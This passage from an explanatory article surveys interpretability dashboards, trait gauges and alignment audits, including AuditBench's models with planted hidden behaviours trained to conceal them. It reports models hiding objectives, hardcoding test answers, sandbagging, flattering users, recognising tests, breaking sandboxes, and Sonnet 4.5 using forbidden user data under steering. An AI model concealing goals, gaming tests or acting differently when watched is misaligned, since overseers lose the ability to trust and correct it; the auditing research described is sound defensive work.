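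The direction may also encode more than the trait it is labeled with. If the invented upper-class users wrote more formally, the probe's direction could combine wealth with formality, and pushing along it would still raise the prices. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a general form of this problem. Suppose a vector v changes the output as intended, and u is a direction that all later layers ignore. Then v and v + u have exactly the same effect, so researchers cannot use steering tests to determine which of them is the model's representation of the trait.

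Comparisons with random vectors help rule out the possibility that any large enough vector would have the same effect. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) includes such a comparison for 13 user attributes in three newer open models, with the random and real vectors tested over the same range of strengths.

A chatbot user may find it more useful to know whether the model is tailoring its answers to her than whether it could guess her gender. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a signal of this tailoring, which users can trigger with small cues such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or writing "no cap". The paper reports that the size of an internal change in certain layers tracks how far the model's answers shift, and that steering against this change suppresses the shift. Unlike TalkTuner's gauges, a gauge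 built on this signal could read zero when the model has enough information to guess a trait but isn't acting on it.

### Nineteen students and their reactions

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg tested TalkTuner with 19 participants, all students according to Weaver. They talked with the chatbot while the panel displayed its estimates of them, and they could change those estimates and see how that affected the answers.

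Chen and colleagues found that people liked seeing the chatbot's internal state, and that this gave them a greater sense of control and helped them notice biased behaviour. Users can repeat a request after changing only the chatbot's estimate of their income or gender, and compare the two answers without pretending to be somebody else. Seven participants said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent.

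The study also found effects on trust, but Weaver describes mixed reactions. Some participants felt validated when the estimates fitted them, while others felt watched. One found it uncomfortable that an AI was analysing who they were. Another said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see and adjust it than have it hidden. The discomfort was partly about the chatbot, which forms these representations with or without a dashboard, so it isn't necessarily a reason to hide them.

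Nineteen people are too few for precise estimates. Seven out of 19 is 37%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 62%, and the other 12 may have agreed without saying so. Students are also probably more comfortable with new software than most chatbot users. More importantly, people can feel in control without making better decisions. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a participant who changed a setting once and got a different answer couldn't be sure the setting was responsible.

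### Readings a user cannot check

Users know their own age and gender, so they can spot a wrong estimate, but they can't tell whether the mistake is in the model or in the probe. Weaver mentions that talking about a transistor radio might move the age estimate to "older adult". If this happens to a 25-year-old radio collector, the model may be treating her as elderly, or the probe may have learned that the invented older users in its training data talked about radios. In the second case, her correction adjusts the model for an error it didn't make and could make the answers worse.

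The percentages are even harder to interpret. Suppose the training conversations contained the four age groups equally often, but only 5% of the people who use the chatbot are older adults. A reading of 70% for "older adult" then reflects evidence that multiplies the odds by seven, from 1 to 3 to 7 to 3. Applied to the real odds of 5 to 95, the same evidence gives a probability of only 27%. Most people would read 70% as "probably", and nobody could work out the lower figure from the panel.

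The dashboard's gender gauge shows confidence only for male and female, so non-binary users have no correct setting to choose. The Harvard researchers originally included a non-binary category but removed it because the generated conversations and the resulting probes had numerous problems, such as confusing gender identity with sexual orientation. Newer work has a similar problem with rare groups. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* leaves three to six of its 44 categories out of the evaluation, depending on the model, because the training data had too few examples.

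### Gauges for the system model

Users can't check a gauge for the system model against facts about themselves. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), a group at the MIT Media Lab, built a display of this kind for *Neural Transparency*, a study in which 80 people used one of two interfaces to design a chatbot. One interface had a circular chart of the chatbot's likely traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, calculated from its instructions, and the other had no chart. Participants misjudged the readings for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The chart significantly increased trust but didn't change how people revised their designs. This is a reason for caution about the second of Viégas and Wattenberg's conjectures, because a display that raises trust without changing what people do could leave them worse off.

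The group's larger study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), randomly assigned 246 people to one of three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. One had no gauge, one had a chart that stayed the same throughout, and one had a chart that updated after every message, with a history of each trait. For each of six traits, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations when it showed the opposite trait from its average when it showed the trait. If v is the resulting vector and a is the activation at the end of the user's message, the raw score is

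s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

After chatting for ten minutes, participants rated the chatbot on all six traits. Their error was the typical difference between their ratings and the gauge's average readings. People with either chart did better than those without one by 0.36 standard deviations, so about 64% of them would do better than the average person without a chart. People with the updating chart did better than those with the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations. Seeing the charts also made people less overconfident about predicting the chatbot.

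This design is much stronger than a study of 19 students, but it measures how well participants agree with the gauge. If the chatbot flattered participants while the sycophancy reading stayed low, a participant who noticed the flattery would score worse than one who copied the reading. The result therefore supports the conjecture that gauges help only as far as their readings are correct.

Karny and colleagues checked the readings by writing system prompts, the hidden instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour, to produce each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores followed these levels closely (R² of at least 0.90 for every trait), and three people confirmed that the prompts matched the intended levels to within about one point. This shows that the gauge can measure how sycophantic the instructions tell the model to be. The evidence is weaker for flattery that develops during a conversation,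 which the researchers most want to catch. When they sent the standard assistant messages designed to make it sycophantic, the sycophancy score rose by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy after messages designed to bring out empathy. The messages may have failed to make the model flatter anyone, or the gauge may have failed to detect it, and a user who sees a low reading can't tell which.

The updating version also labels the trait that changed most after each message "Behavioral Swing". Some trait always changes most, so the label can appear even when nothing important has happened. Viégas and Wattenberg had suggested highlighting sudden changes, and showing the label only for changes above a minimum size would be closer to that.

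### Privacy and the people who see the panel

Viégas and Wattenberg warned in 2023 that an accurate reading can be unwelcome. A programmer might be insulted to see a low estimate of her skill, and automatic guesses about gender cause many problems. The two researchers suggested asking whether each reading is true, necessary and kind. Anyone standing nearby can also see a trait shown on the screen, which could matter a great deal to a teenager on a shared computer.

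The larger risk is that the company running the chatbot can take the same readings without displaying them. Weaver, writing for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in December 2025, cites Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealership's AI assistant that gets a good estimate of how much a customer is ready to spend from a friendly conversation. The essay suggests that chatbot providers pass internal readings on to other software, which would make both useful panels and this kind of profiling easier to build. Even a well-meant control can reveal information, because a user who corrects "adolescent" to "adult" tells the company something about her age that it had only guessed at. A switch that turned off tailoring altogether, using the sort of signal that *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization* describes, wouldn't require her to disclose anything.

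Users could also misuse the controls. On his website, Chen describes another study from 2024, which found that ChatGPT was more likely to refuse sensitive requests from users who appeared to be younger, female or Asian-American. That is a good reason to let people see how a chatbot has classified them. But if an open model's refusals depended on its user model in the same way, a child could get past some of them by setting the age to "adult".

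Weaver's article is about TalkTuner, not a newer system, and two of its details are doubtful. Weaver lists race among the displayed traits, but the researchers' probes cover age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Weaver also writes that the chatbot became more accurate as more people used it. Nothing in the method would cause this, because neither the model nor the probes learn from one user to the next. An estimate can, however, improve within a conversation as the user writes more.

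The article also reports on a 2025 workshop at the Berkman Klein Center, where some participants worried that probes reflect stereotypes more than insight and that simple panels can obscure a complicated system. They proposed testing with real conversations instead of synthetic ones, giving users access to the traits inferred about them, and creating incentives for companies to open their models. Those incentives matter most for anyone who wants a TalkTuner panel on a commercial chatbot, because only a company that holds the model's weights can measure its internal state.

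## Audits of language models for hidden problems

A developer that has a model's weights can take internal readings before release to look for problems that the model's answers don't reveal. Researchers use the term "alignment auditing" for the search for hidden or unintended behaviour. Nobody has a full list of what is wrong with a commercial model, so it is hard to tell whether internal readings help auditors. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditors may have missed something. Several groups have therefore planted problems in models and counted how often auditors find them.

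### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then had four teams look for it without telling them what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from a training process in ways the developers didn't intend. The researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective, so that the teams couldn't find it just by asking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

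People can find a planted objective in a model that conceals it, at least sometimes. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The game is even weaker evidence about which tools matter. If only one team had lacked access to the model's features, a single failure would have a one in four chance of falling on that team even if the features were useless. Teams also combine what they learn from several tools, so a success doesn't show how much searching through features contributed.

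Some techniques from the game don't involve the model's internals. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when answering as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

Human auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the game. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic later replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time, but they tested the agents on the same model with the same objective. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests. Testing a tool on one planted problem, or a handful, can't show whether it would work on a different one.

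### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, some versions favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and some invent citations when asked for sources on AI safety. Others flatter the user, or write programs that pass impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. All the versions play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

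Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed PRISM-4 behaving in the chosen way. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents, which said that PRISM-4 had behaved that way in evaluations but did not demonstrate the behaviour.

Many of the models confessed when asked. The researchers collected the prompts that produced confessions and had a language model rewrite the replies so that they revealed nothing. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO made the models harder to audit. Combining two ways of planting each of 14 behaviours with two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

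The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model and change the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every combination of model and tool, for a total of 11,648 audits. Ten guesses is a lenient standard, because an agent could include "flatters the user" in any list without evidence. But the agent without an extra tool also had ten guesses, so the comparison between tools is still fair.

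Five of the tools used the model's internals:

- The sparse-autoencoder tool ran 50 general questions through the target and listed the 50 most active features at each token, using a Goodfire dictionary for layer 50. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme.
- The logit lens decoded words from the same layer and kept the tokens where they differed most from the final prediction.
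- Activation oracles answered questions about the activations at layer 40.
- Two steering tools showed the agent a normal reply next to one in which the researchers had pushed the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

The other tools only changed how the agent obtained text. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue. With text completion, the target continued raw text outside any conversation. Three "scaffolded" tools had a helper model write varied inputs for prefilling, text completion or user persona sampling, run them all, and return the results together. Another tool, Petri, supplied 50 conversations that a different auditing agent had already held with the target.

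### Tools that read text did better

| Extra tool | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to activations. The five internal tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, document-trained models without KTO training, where they averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models without KTO training, and on KTO-trained models they did three or four percentage points worse than chat alone. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best of the five. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave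 little benefit on any type of model.

Even the best text tools helped little on the hardest targets, the conversation-trained models with KTO. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve scored below it. The agent found the behaviour in only 22.2% of these audits on average.

Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case. A model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation showed this scepticism only when a specific law came up. The agent that could only chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With the feature list, the agent succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. The improvement from sparse autoencoders may also be larger than it would be on an unfamiliar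 model, because this model was among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools.

In a second case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The internal tools failed completely. The feature list came from 50 general questions, and a feature that matters only when somebody mentions Anthropic may never become active on them. A scaffolded tool had the model write messages as the user, and in some of these the user claimed to work for Anthropic, which the agent then investigated. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

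### Useful evidence that the agent didn't use

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained information about the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool it was given. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolded versions of these techniques did much of this work automatically, which helps explain why they scored so much higher than the plain versions.

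A tool can also distract an agent from better evidence. The agent that could only chat identified one model's strong views on animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, while the agent that was also given Petri's conversations did so in only 37. The second agent relied on those conversations and questioned the model about a third as often. Steering models towards honesty was worse, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead.

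The third reason applies most directly to feature dashboards. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. Someone who knows about the hardcoding can easily see the connection, but the agent didn't see it and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Any dashboard example that looks convincing once the answer is known may be just as unhelpful to someone who doesn't know it, because choosing the right explanation from thousands is much harder than agreeing with it afterwards.

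The planted behaviours came from narrow extra training on one base model, which may leave clearer traces than problems that develop gradually. The benchmark is therefore fairly good evidence that a feature list is not enough for an agent like this one, but a more capable agent or an experienced person might do better with the same features.

### Ranking features before a release

Developers face the same problem when they don't know a model's faults in advance. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the test report released with the model in 2025, describes one way to reduce a dictionary of more than a million features to a list short enough for people to read.

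Anthropic ranked the features by how much they had changed during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on a snapshot (a saved copy of the model) from this stage. They then ran the same texts through an early snapshot and the final model. If a_i(t) is the activation of feature i on token t and there are N tokens, the feature's change is

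Δ_i = (1/N) Σ_t [a_i,final(t) − a_i,early(t)]

They used one dictionary for both because separately trained dictionaries differ. They also confirmed that reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable across snapshots. These averages could stay stable even if the model had learned a single new concept that the dictionary has no feature for.

The average also favours features that are active often. In an invented example with 10,000 tokens, a formatting feature is active on half of them and rises there from 2.0 to 2.2, so its average rises by 0.1. Another feature rises from 0 to 20 on ten tokens about a cover-up, so its average rises by only 0.02. The formatting feature ranks higher, although an auditor would want to see the change in the second feature.

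The published lists contain a lot of formatting features. On honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the feature that increased most was "Fake or suspicious content", but the top ten also included features for word fragments, colons after field names, and JavaScript code. For ordinary chat questions, the list consists mostly of features for markers that show where a message begins. On a test about financial crimes, the top feature was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay" by a person. The feature may respond to role-play in general, or the label may be wrong, and the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which.

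Anthropic also monitored the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, across many transcripts from reinforcement learning. *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of the model's system card, describes an automated system that repeatedly sampled transcripts during post-training and checked features for concepts the researchers had chosen, such as reward hacking, deception and distress. The system flagged transcripts where a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary.

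This method can catch a rare but strong activation that an average would hide. But if the percentile comes from the same transcripts, the system flags about 1% of them for each feature, whether or not anything is wrong. With 100,000 transcripts, that would be about 1,000 per feature, and someone would still have to read them to find out how many contain a real problem.

The same summary describes two further steps. The researchers estimated which features mattered for a particular action with gradient attribution, which multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it:

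effect_i ≈ a_i × ∂y/∂a_i

A feature with an activation of 10 and a rate of 0.01 scores 0.1, while one with an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.5 scores 1.0, so the less active feature is more important here. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, which is why steering is a useful follow-up to check what the model actually does.

### Suspicion of being tested

In the Sonnet 4.5 rankings, features related to fake, fictional or machine-generated text became considerably more active over post-training on several tests of misbehaviour. Anthropic interpreted this as the model increasingly representing the situation as a test. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

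The labels came from the usual dashboard evidence. For example, the feature labeled "Fake or suspicious content" was active on false statements and made-up terms, and promoted the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The researchers then suppressed this feature and nine others, along with four directions they had calculated from pairs of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

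Suppressing these directions could make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more, particularly by helping with misuse, though the effect varied with the scenario and the direction. In one scenario, the model had access to 4.1 million samples of user data marked "DO NOT USE". It normally did not use them, but with the "fake or suspicious" feature suppressed, it trained on the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

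This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that it represents suspicion of a test. A feature that promotes "fraud" might help the model detect that a request is dishonest, whether the situation is real or staged. Suppressing it would then increase misconduct without changing the model's representation of being tested. This objection applies less to the directions from pairs of prompts, because the prompts in each pair differ mainly in whether the scenario is real.

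Anthropic also tested whether the features predict behaviour when nobody interferes with them. The researchers sampled ten responses from an early snapshot to each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore explain a small part of why the model's behaviour varies between attempts.

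Even when suppression had its strongest effects, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than the earlier models Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also says that the results don't reveal a secretly misaligned model. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. However, its good results on artificial tests could overstate how well it will behave in real use. No features for deception or secrecy stood out in the rankings, but Anthropic doesn't treat this as proof that there was no deception.

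The issue has continued in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of two more models on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Readers can see openly expressed suspicion in a model's text without a dashboard, but the text alone doesn't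 show whether the model also recognises tests without mentioning them.

### Simpler methods on known tasks

Anthropic's researchers also found signs of this suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 without using features. They compared the scores that two models give each possible next token, then exaggerated the difference:

amplified = new + α × (new − old)

If the new model gives a word a score of 2 and the old model gives it 1, setting α to 1 raises the score to 3. Text generated this way described the honeypots as tests more often, and often earlier in the response. The method needs only the two models' output scores, not a dictionary or labels. But it doesn't identify an internal direction to suppress, so it couldn't have replaced the steering experiments.

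Other comparisons from 2025 are less favourable to sparse autoencoders. AxBench, a benchmark that uses Google's Gemma 2 models, tests how well different methods steer a model to write about a concept and detect the concept in text. For steering, putting the request in the prompt worked better than any of the tested methods that edit activations. For detection, subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it worked better than using sparse-autoencoder features.

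*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes that use sparse autoencoder features with standard classifiers that use the original activations. It tested them under difficult conditions where the features might have been expected to help, such as few training examples or incorrect labels. The feature probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent overall advantage.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and found that an ordinary linear probe on the activations worked better than probes on sparse autoencoder features for kinds of requests that weren't in the training data. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that December.

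These results make sense because a probe can use everything in the activation, including what a sparse autoencoder discards. A developer who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples should probably begin with a probe or a prompt.

### Finding a problem nobody has named

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that detecting a known problem differs from discovering an unknown one. Nobody can collect labelled examples of a fault no one has thought of, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains many features that no person chose. An Anthropic system card has headings that match this distinction. "Unsupervised model diffing" covers comparing models without choosing features in advance, and "Targeted feature monitoring" covers watching selected features.

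The distinction is sound, but auditors can also search for unknown problems without features, by generating varied text and reading it, as the scaffolded tools in AuditBench do. Text tools performed better in those audits even though the agent didn't know which behaviour it was looking for.

The benchmark may, however, underestimate feature lists that compare two versions of a model, because its sparse-autoencoder tool showed the most active features in one model without comparing them with the original Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others in which an agent compared activations before and after extra training. It identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. But narrow training of this kind leaves unusually readable traces, and the title of a 2026 paper by Elias Kempf and colleagues, *Simple LLM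 baselines are competitive for model diffing*, suggests that simpler methods can perform about as well.

Agents using natural language autoencoders also beat baselines in an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, according to the tool's developers. This is evidence that seeing a model's internals helps auditors, but not that lists of features do.

The Sonnet 4.5 ranking is closer to discovery than any probe, because nobody had to choose "Fake or suspicious content" before it reached the top of the list. But the researchers already knew that the model was mentioning tests more often, which probably helped them decide which of the ten entries deserved attention. They had no such clue for the role-play feature at the top of the financial-crimes list. A ranking like this could list an unforeseen problem under a dull or misleading label, and the reader might miss it.

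An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Researchers could see the problem in its replies but did not know the cause. Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders helped them find the training data responsible. Searching the training data directly for answers in a different language from the question might have found the same examples.

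## Which views remain useful as models grow

The researchers who traced Claude Opus 4.6's language problem could start from replies they already knew were wrong. An auditor with no known symptom has to start with everything the model might contain. For a sense of scale, the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet had 33,554,432 features.

### Pages, pixels and pairs

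At one minute per feature page, reading the whole dictionary would take about 559,000 hours, or 280 years for someone who reads 2,000 hours a year. Skipping the dead features would still leave about 100 years of work.

A map is meant to show the whole dictionary on one screen, but a 4K screen has only about 8.3 million pixels (3,840 × 2,160), roughly one for every four features. If a dot must be 10 pixels wide and 10 high to be clickable, the screen has room for about 83,000 dots, a quarter of one per cent of the dictionary. The map therefore has to merge or omit features, and what the reader sees depends on the rule for doing so.

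Some behaviour may depend on combinations, as in Neel Nanda's example of two neurons that are dangerous only together. A table with one entry for every pair of features would have

33,554,432 × 33,554,431 / 2 ≈ 563 trillion entries.

A table of every pair of features in the dictionary, at two bytes per pair, would fill about 1.1 petabytes, a hundredth of what Google DeepMind stored to make Gemma Scope 2. A company could store it, but nobody could read it. Doubling the dictionary doubles the number of pages and quadruples the number of pairs, without increasing how much fits on a screen.

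Estimating a proportion does not get harder as the dictionary grows. Someone who reads 400 random pages, which takes less than seven hours, can estimate the share of accurate labels to within about 5 percentage points, whether the dictionary has 34,000 features or 34 million. But if only 100 of the 34 million features concern a hidden problem, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 0.1%.

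### Starting from a prompt or a question

Views limited to one prompt avoid most of this growth. In all three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, although the largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest. Reading one page for each of 300 features would take five hours at a minute per page, and those features form only about 45,000 pairs.

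Prompt length matters more. If each token activates 300 features in a layer, a ten-token question produces 3,000 activations, while a 10,000-token record of an agent's work produces 3 million. The neuron-removal tests on the Gemma 3 family showed that larger models can also use more units per token.

Asking a specific question shortens the list of features further. Templeton and colleagues used gradient attribution to estimate, in a single calculation, how much each active feature favoured one answer over another. Removing a feature measures its effect directly but requires a separate run of the model for every feature at every token, so they often used the estimates to choose which features to remove. In their published case studies, they tested every active feature this way, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects. The estimates are therefore a useful filter,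 though they will sometimes rank an important feature too low.

Choosing a position in the text can also narrow down which features to inspect. When the researchers told Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which its architecture doesn't allow. They looked at the features active just before this reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, without having to search a million pages or guess beforehand that conflict would be relevant. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. However, strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the conflict feature caused the original false claim.

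Filters can also remove what the researcher is looking for. To study how Sonnet represents itself, the team asked it questions such as "How do you feel?" and discarded features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, androids and insincere replies like "I'm fine". They didn't include a feature for assistants and dialogue that the researchers suspect is important to Sonnet's persona, probably because that feature is active in conversations about anything, including the weather. When the researchers set that feature to a negative value, Sonnet answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person.

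### Seven kinds of view

| View | Question it answers | What grows with scale | Who can read it | Main way of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Which features or activations are similar? | Items competing for a fixed number of pixels | Anyone can browse; conclusions need a specialist | Flattening distorts distances |
| Feature dashboard | What activates this feature, and what does it promote? | Number of pages | Someone with a little training, in minutes | The strongest examples hide what the feature usually responds to |
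| Neuron audit | How many neurons have one main meaning? | Neurons, and combinations of them | Specialists and research agents | A generous judge can find a theme in any mixture |
| Attribution graph | Which features led to this answer? | Prompt length, layers and the cost of training a transcoder | Experienced researchers, in an hour or two | The substitute model may work differently from the original |
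| Description in words | What does this activation represent? | Number of tokens to describe | Anyone | Fluent text can contain invented details |
| Gauge | How strongly is a chosen property present? | Very little | Chatbot users | The model may not use what the probe detects |
| Ranking across transcripts | Which conversations deserve attention? | Number and length of transcripts | Auditors and AI agents | A problem missing from the sample or the scoring rule never reaches the top |

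A gauge stays small because someone has already chosen the property it measures. Using a map doesn't require that choice, but the reader has far more to look through.

Rankings are unusual because the number of transcripts depends on how much people use or test a model, not on its size. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses AI to find faulty tasks and unexpected behaviour in transcripts of agents' work. The tool turns a vague description of a behaviour into a concrete rubric, according to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025). For example, someone searching for "laziness" would have to decide whether an agent that stops to ask for help counts as lazy.

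Any ranking also depends on which conversations are in the collection. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had Petri hold conversations based on 106 instructions, then kept the 50 that scored highest on a combined measure of how concerning and bizarre they were. When given these transcripts, the auditing agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 when it could only chat. It did worse on some other behaviours, partly because the instructions mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage.

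### Overview first, then filtering, then details

Designers of other large displays have dealt with similar problems. *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) proposed the rule "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand", which Shneiderman had rediscovered in ten projects. The user first sees the whole collection, then zooms in on the interesting part and filters out the rest, and finally opens individual items. Shneiderman thought opening items should be easy once only a few dozen remain.

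He suggests that one step from an overview to a detailed view can magnify by a factor of 3 to 30. If each step cut the number of features by a factor of 30, four steps would take a reader from 33.5 million features to about 41.

Four clicks are easy to make, but the reader has to know where to click. After the first step, each region would still contain about 1.1 million features under a broad label such as "science" or "emotions". Someone who wants to know whether a model hides its mistakes could reasonably open "emotions", "software" or "law", and the relevant features might be spread over all three.

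Filtering is also less reliable for features than for the collections Shneiderman had in mind. In one of his examples, a user selects a director and sees only that director's films. Film credits list the director, but a feature's label is usually a language model's guess. If the label is wrong, the filter removes the feature, and the user never opens the page that would have revealed the mistake.

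An overview of a dictionary also looks the same whatever prompt the model is processing, so it can't show why the model gave a particular answer. It is better suited to questions about the dictionary itself. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in their two larger dictionaries, but not in the smallest.

Shneiderman called his rule only a starting point. He noted that a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans, but not where the city is, may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map. Similarly, someone who opens a dashboard with a concept already in mind may do better with a list of concepts than with a map of them.

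### From a concept to a feature with ConceptViz

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage tool that starts with a search. The tool covers one dictionary for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, or about 426,000 in total. The feature labels come from Neuronpedia.

1. **Identification.** The user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording. The tool turns the query and all the labels into vectors and finds the labels closest to the query. It then ranks the layers by how many features each contributes to the top 10, the top 100 and the top 1,000, and averages the three ranks. A layer that comes first, third and second has an average rank of 2.
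2. **Interpretation.** A UMAP map of the chosen layer marks the query with a pin and highlights the matching features. Clicking on a feature brings up its promoted words and example texts.
3. **Validation.** The user types new text to see whether the feature responds, then steers the model at several strengths and compares the outputs.

The second stage includes a chart that most feature pages lack. It ranks the example texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match its label. If the label is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. A text that activates the feature strongly but matches the label poorly may reveal something the label leaves out. A text that matches the label closely but activates the feature only weakly suggests that the label is too broad.

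In one demonstration, a user searched for "plant" and found feature 983 in layer 4, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The chart showed a text that activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly. It used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responds at least partly to the word itself. Strengthening the feature made the model write more about plants when continuing a sentence about a garden, so the feature is also tied to the botanical meaning.

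In another demonstration, a user compared two features related to superheroes. One, feature 9638, responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that it represents characters from entertainment franchises. This is a sensible hypothesis, but a handful of names isn't enough to rule out alternatives, such as that the feature represents modern characters in general.

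Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer-science students, all with some experience researching language models. After 20 minutes of training, the students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a subject of their choice. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were 4.42 to 4.58 for the tool's six parts and 4.67 for the overall workflow. One participant noted that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything informative.

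The students clearly liked the tool, but the study reports only ratings and comments. It does not report whether the students chose the right feature or how they would have done with an ordinary search box, so it is weak evidence that ConceptViz leads people to better conclusions.

The interactive parts remained responsive with up to a million features, and Li and colleagues expect the UMAP calculation to take the most computation for larger dictionaries. A more basic limitation is that the search, like Concept Explorer's map, relies on labels, so a feature with the wrong label may never appear. Templeton and colleagues searched by activation instead. They ran a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model, took the five most active features on the last token, and only then looked at labels. This takes a little more computation but can find a feature regardless of its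 label.

### Letting an AI system choose what to show

Monitor, an interface that Transluce released in 2024, uses an AI system to select and group the neurons the user sees. *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the organisation's founders, describes Monitor as a way to question and steer a model's features.

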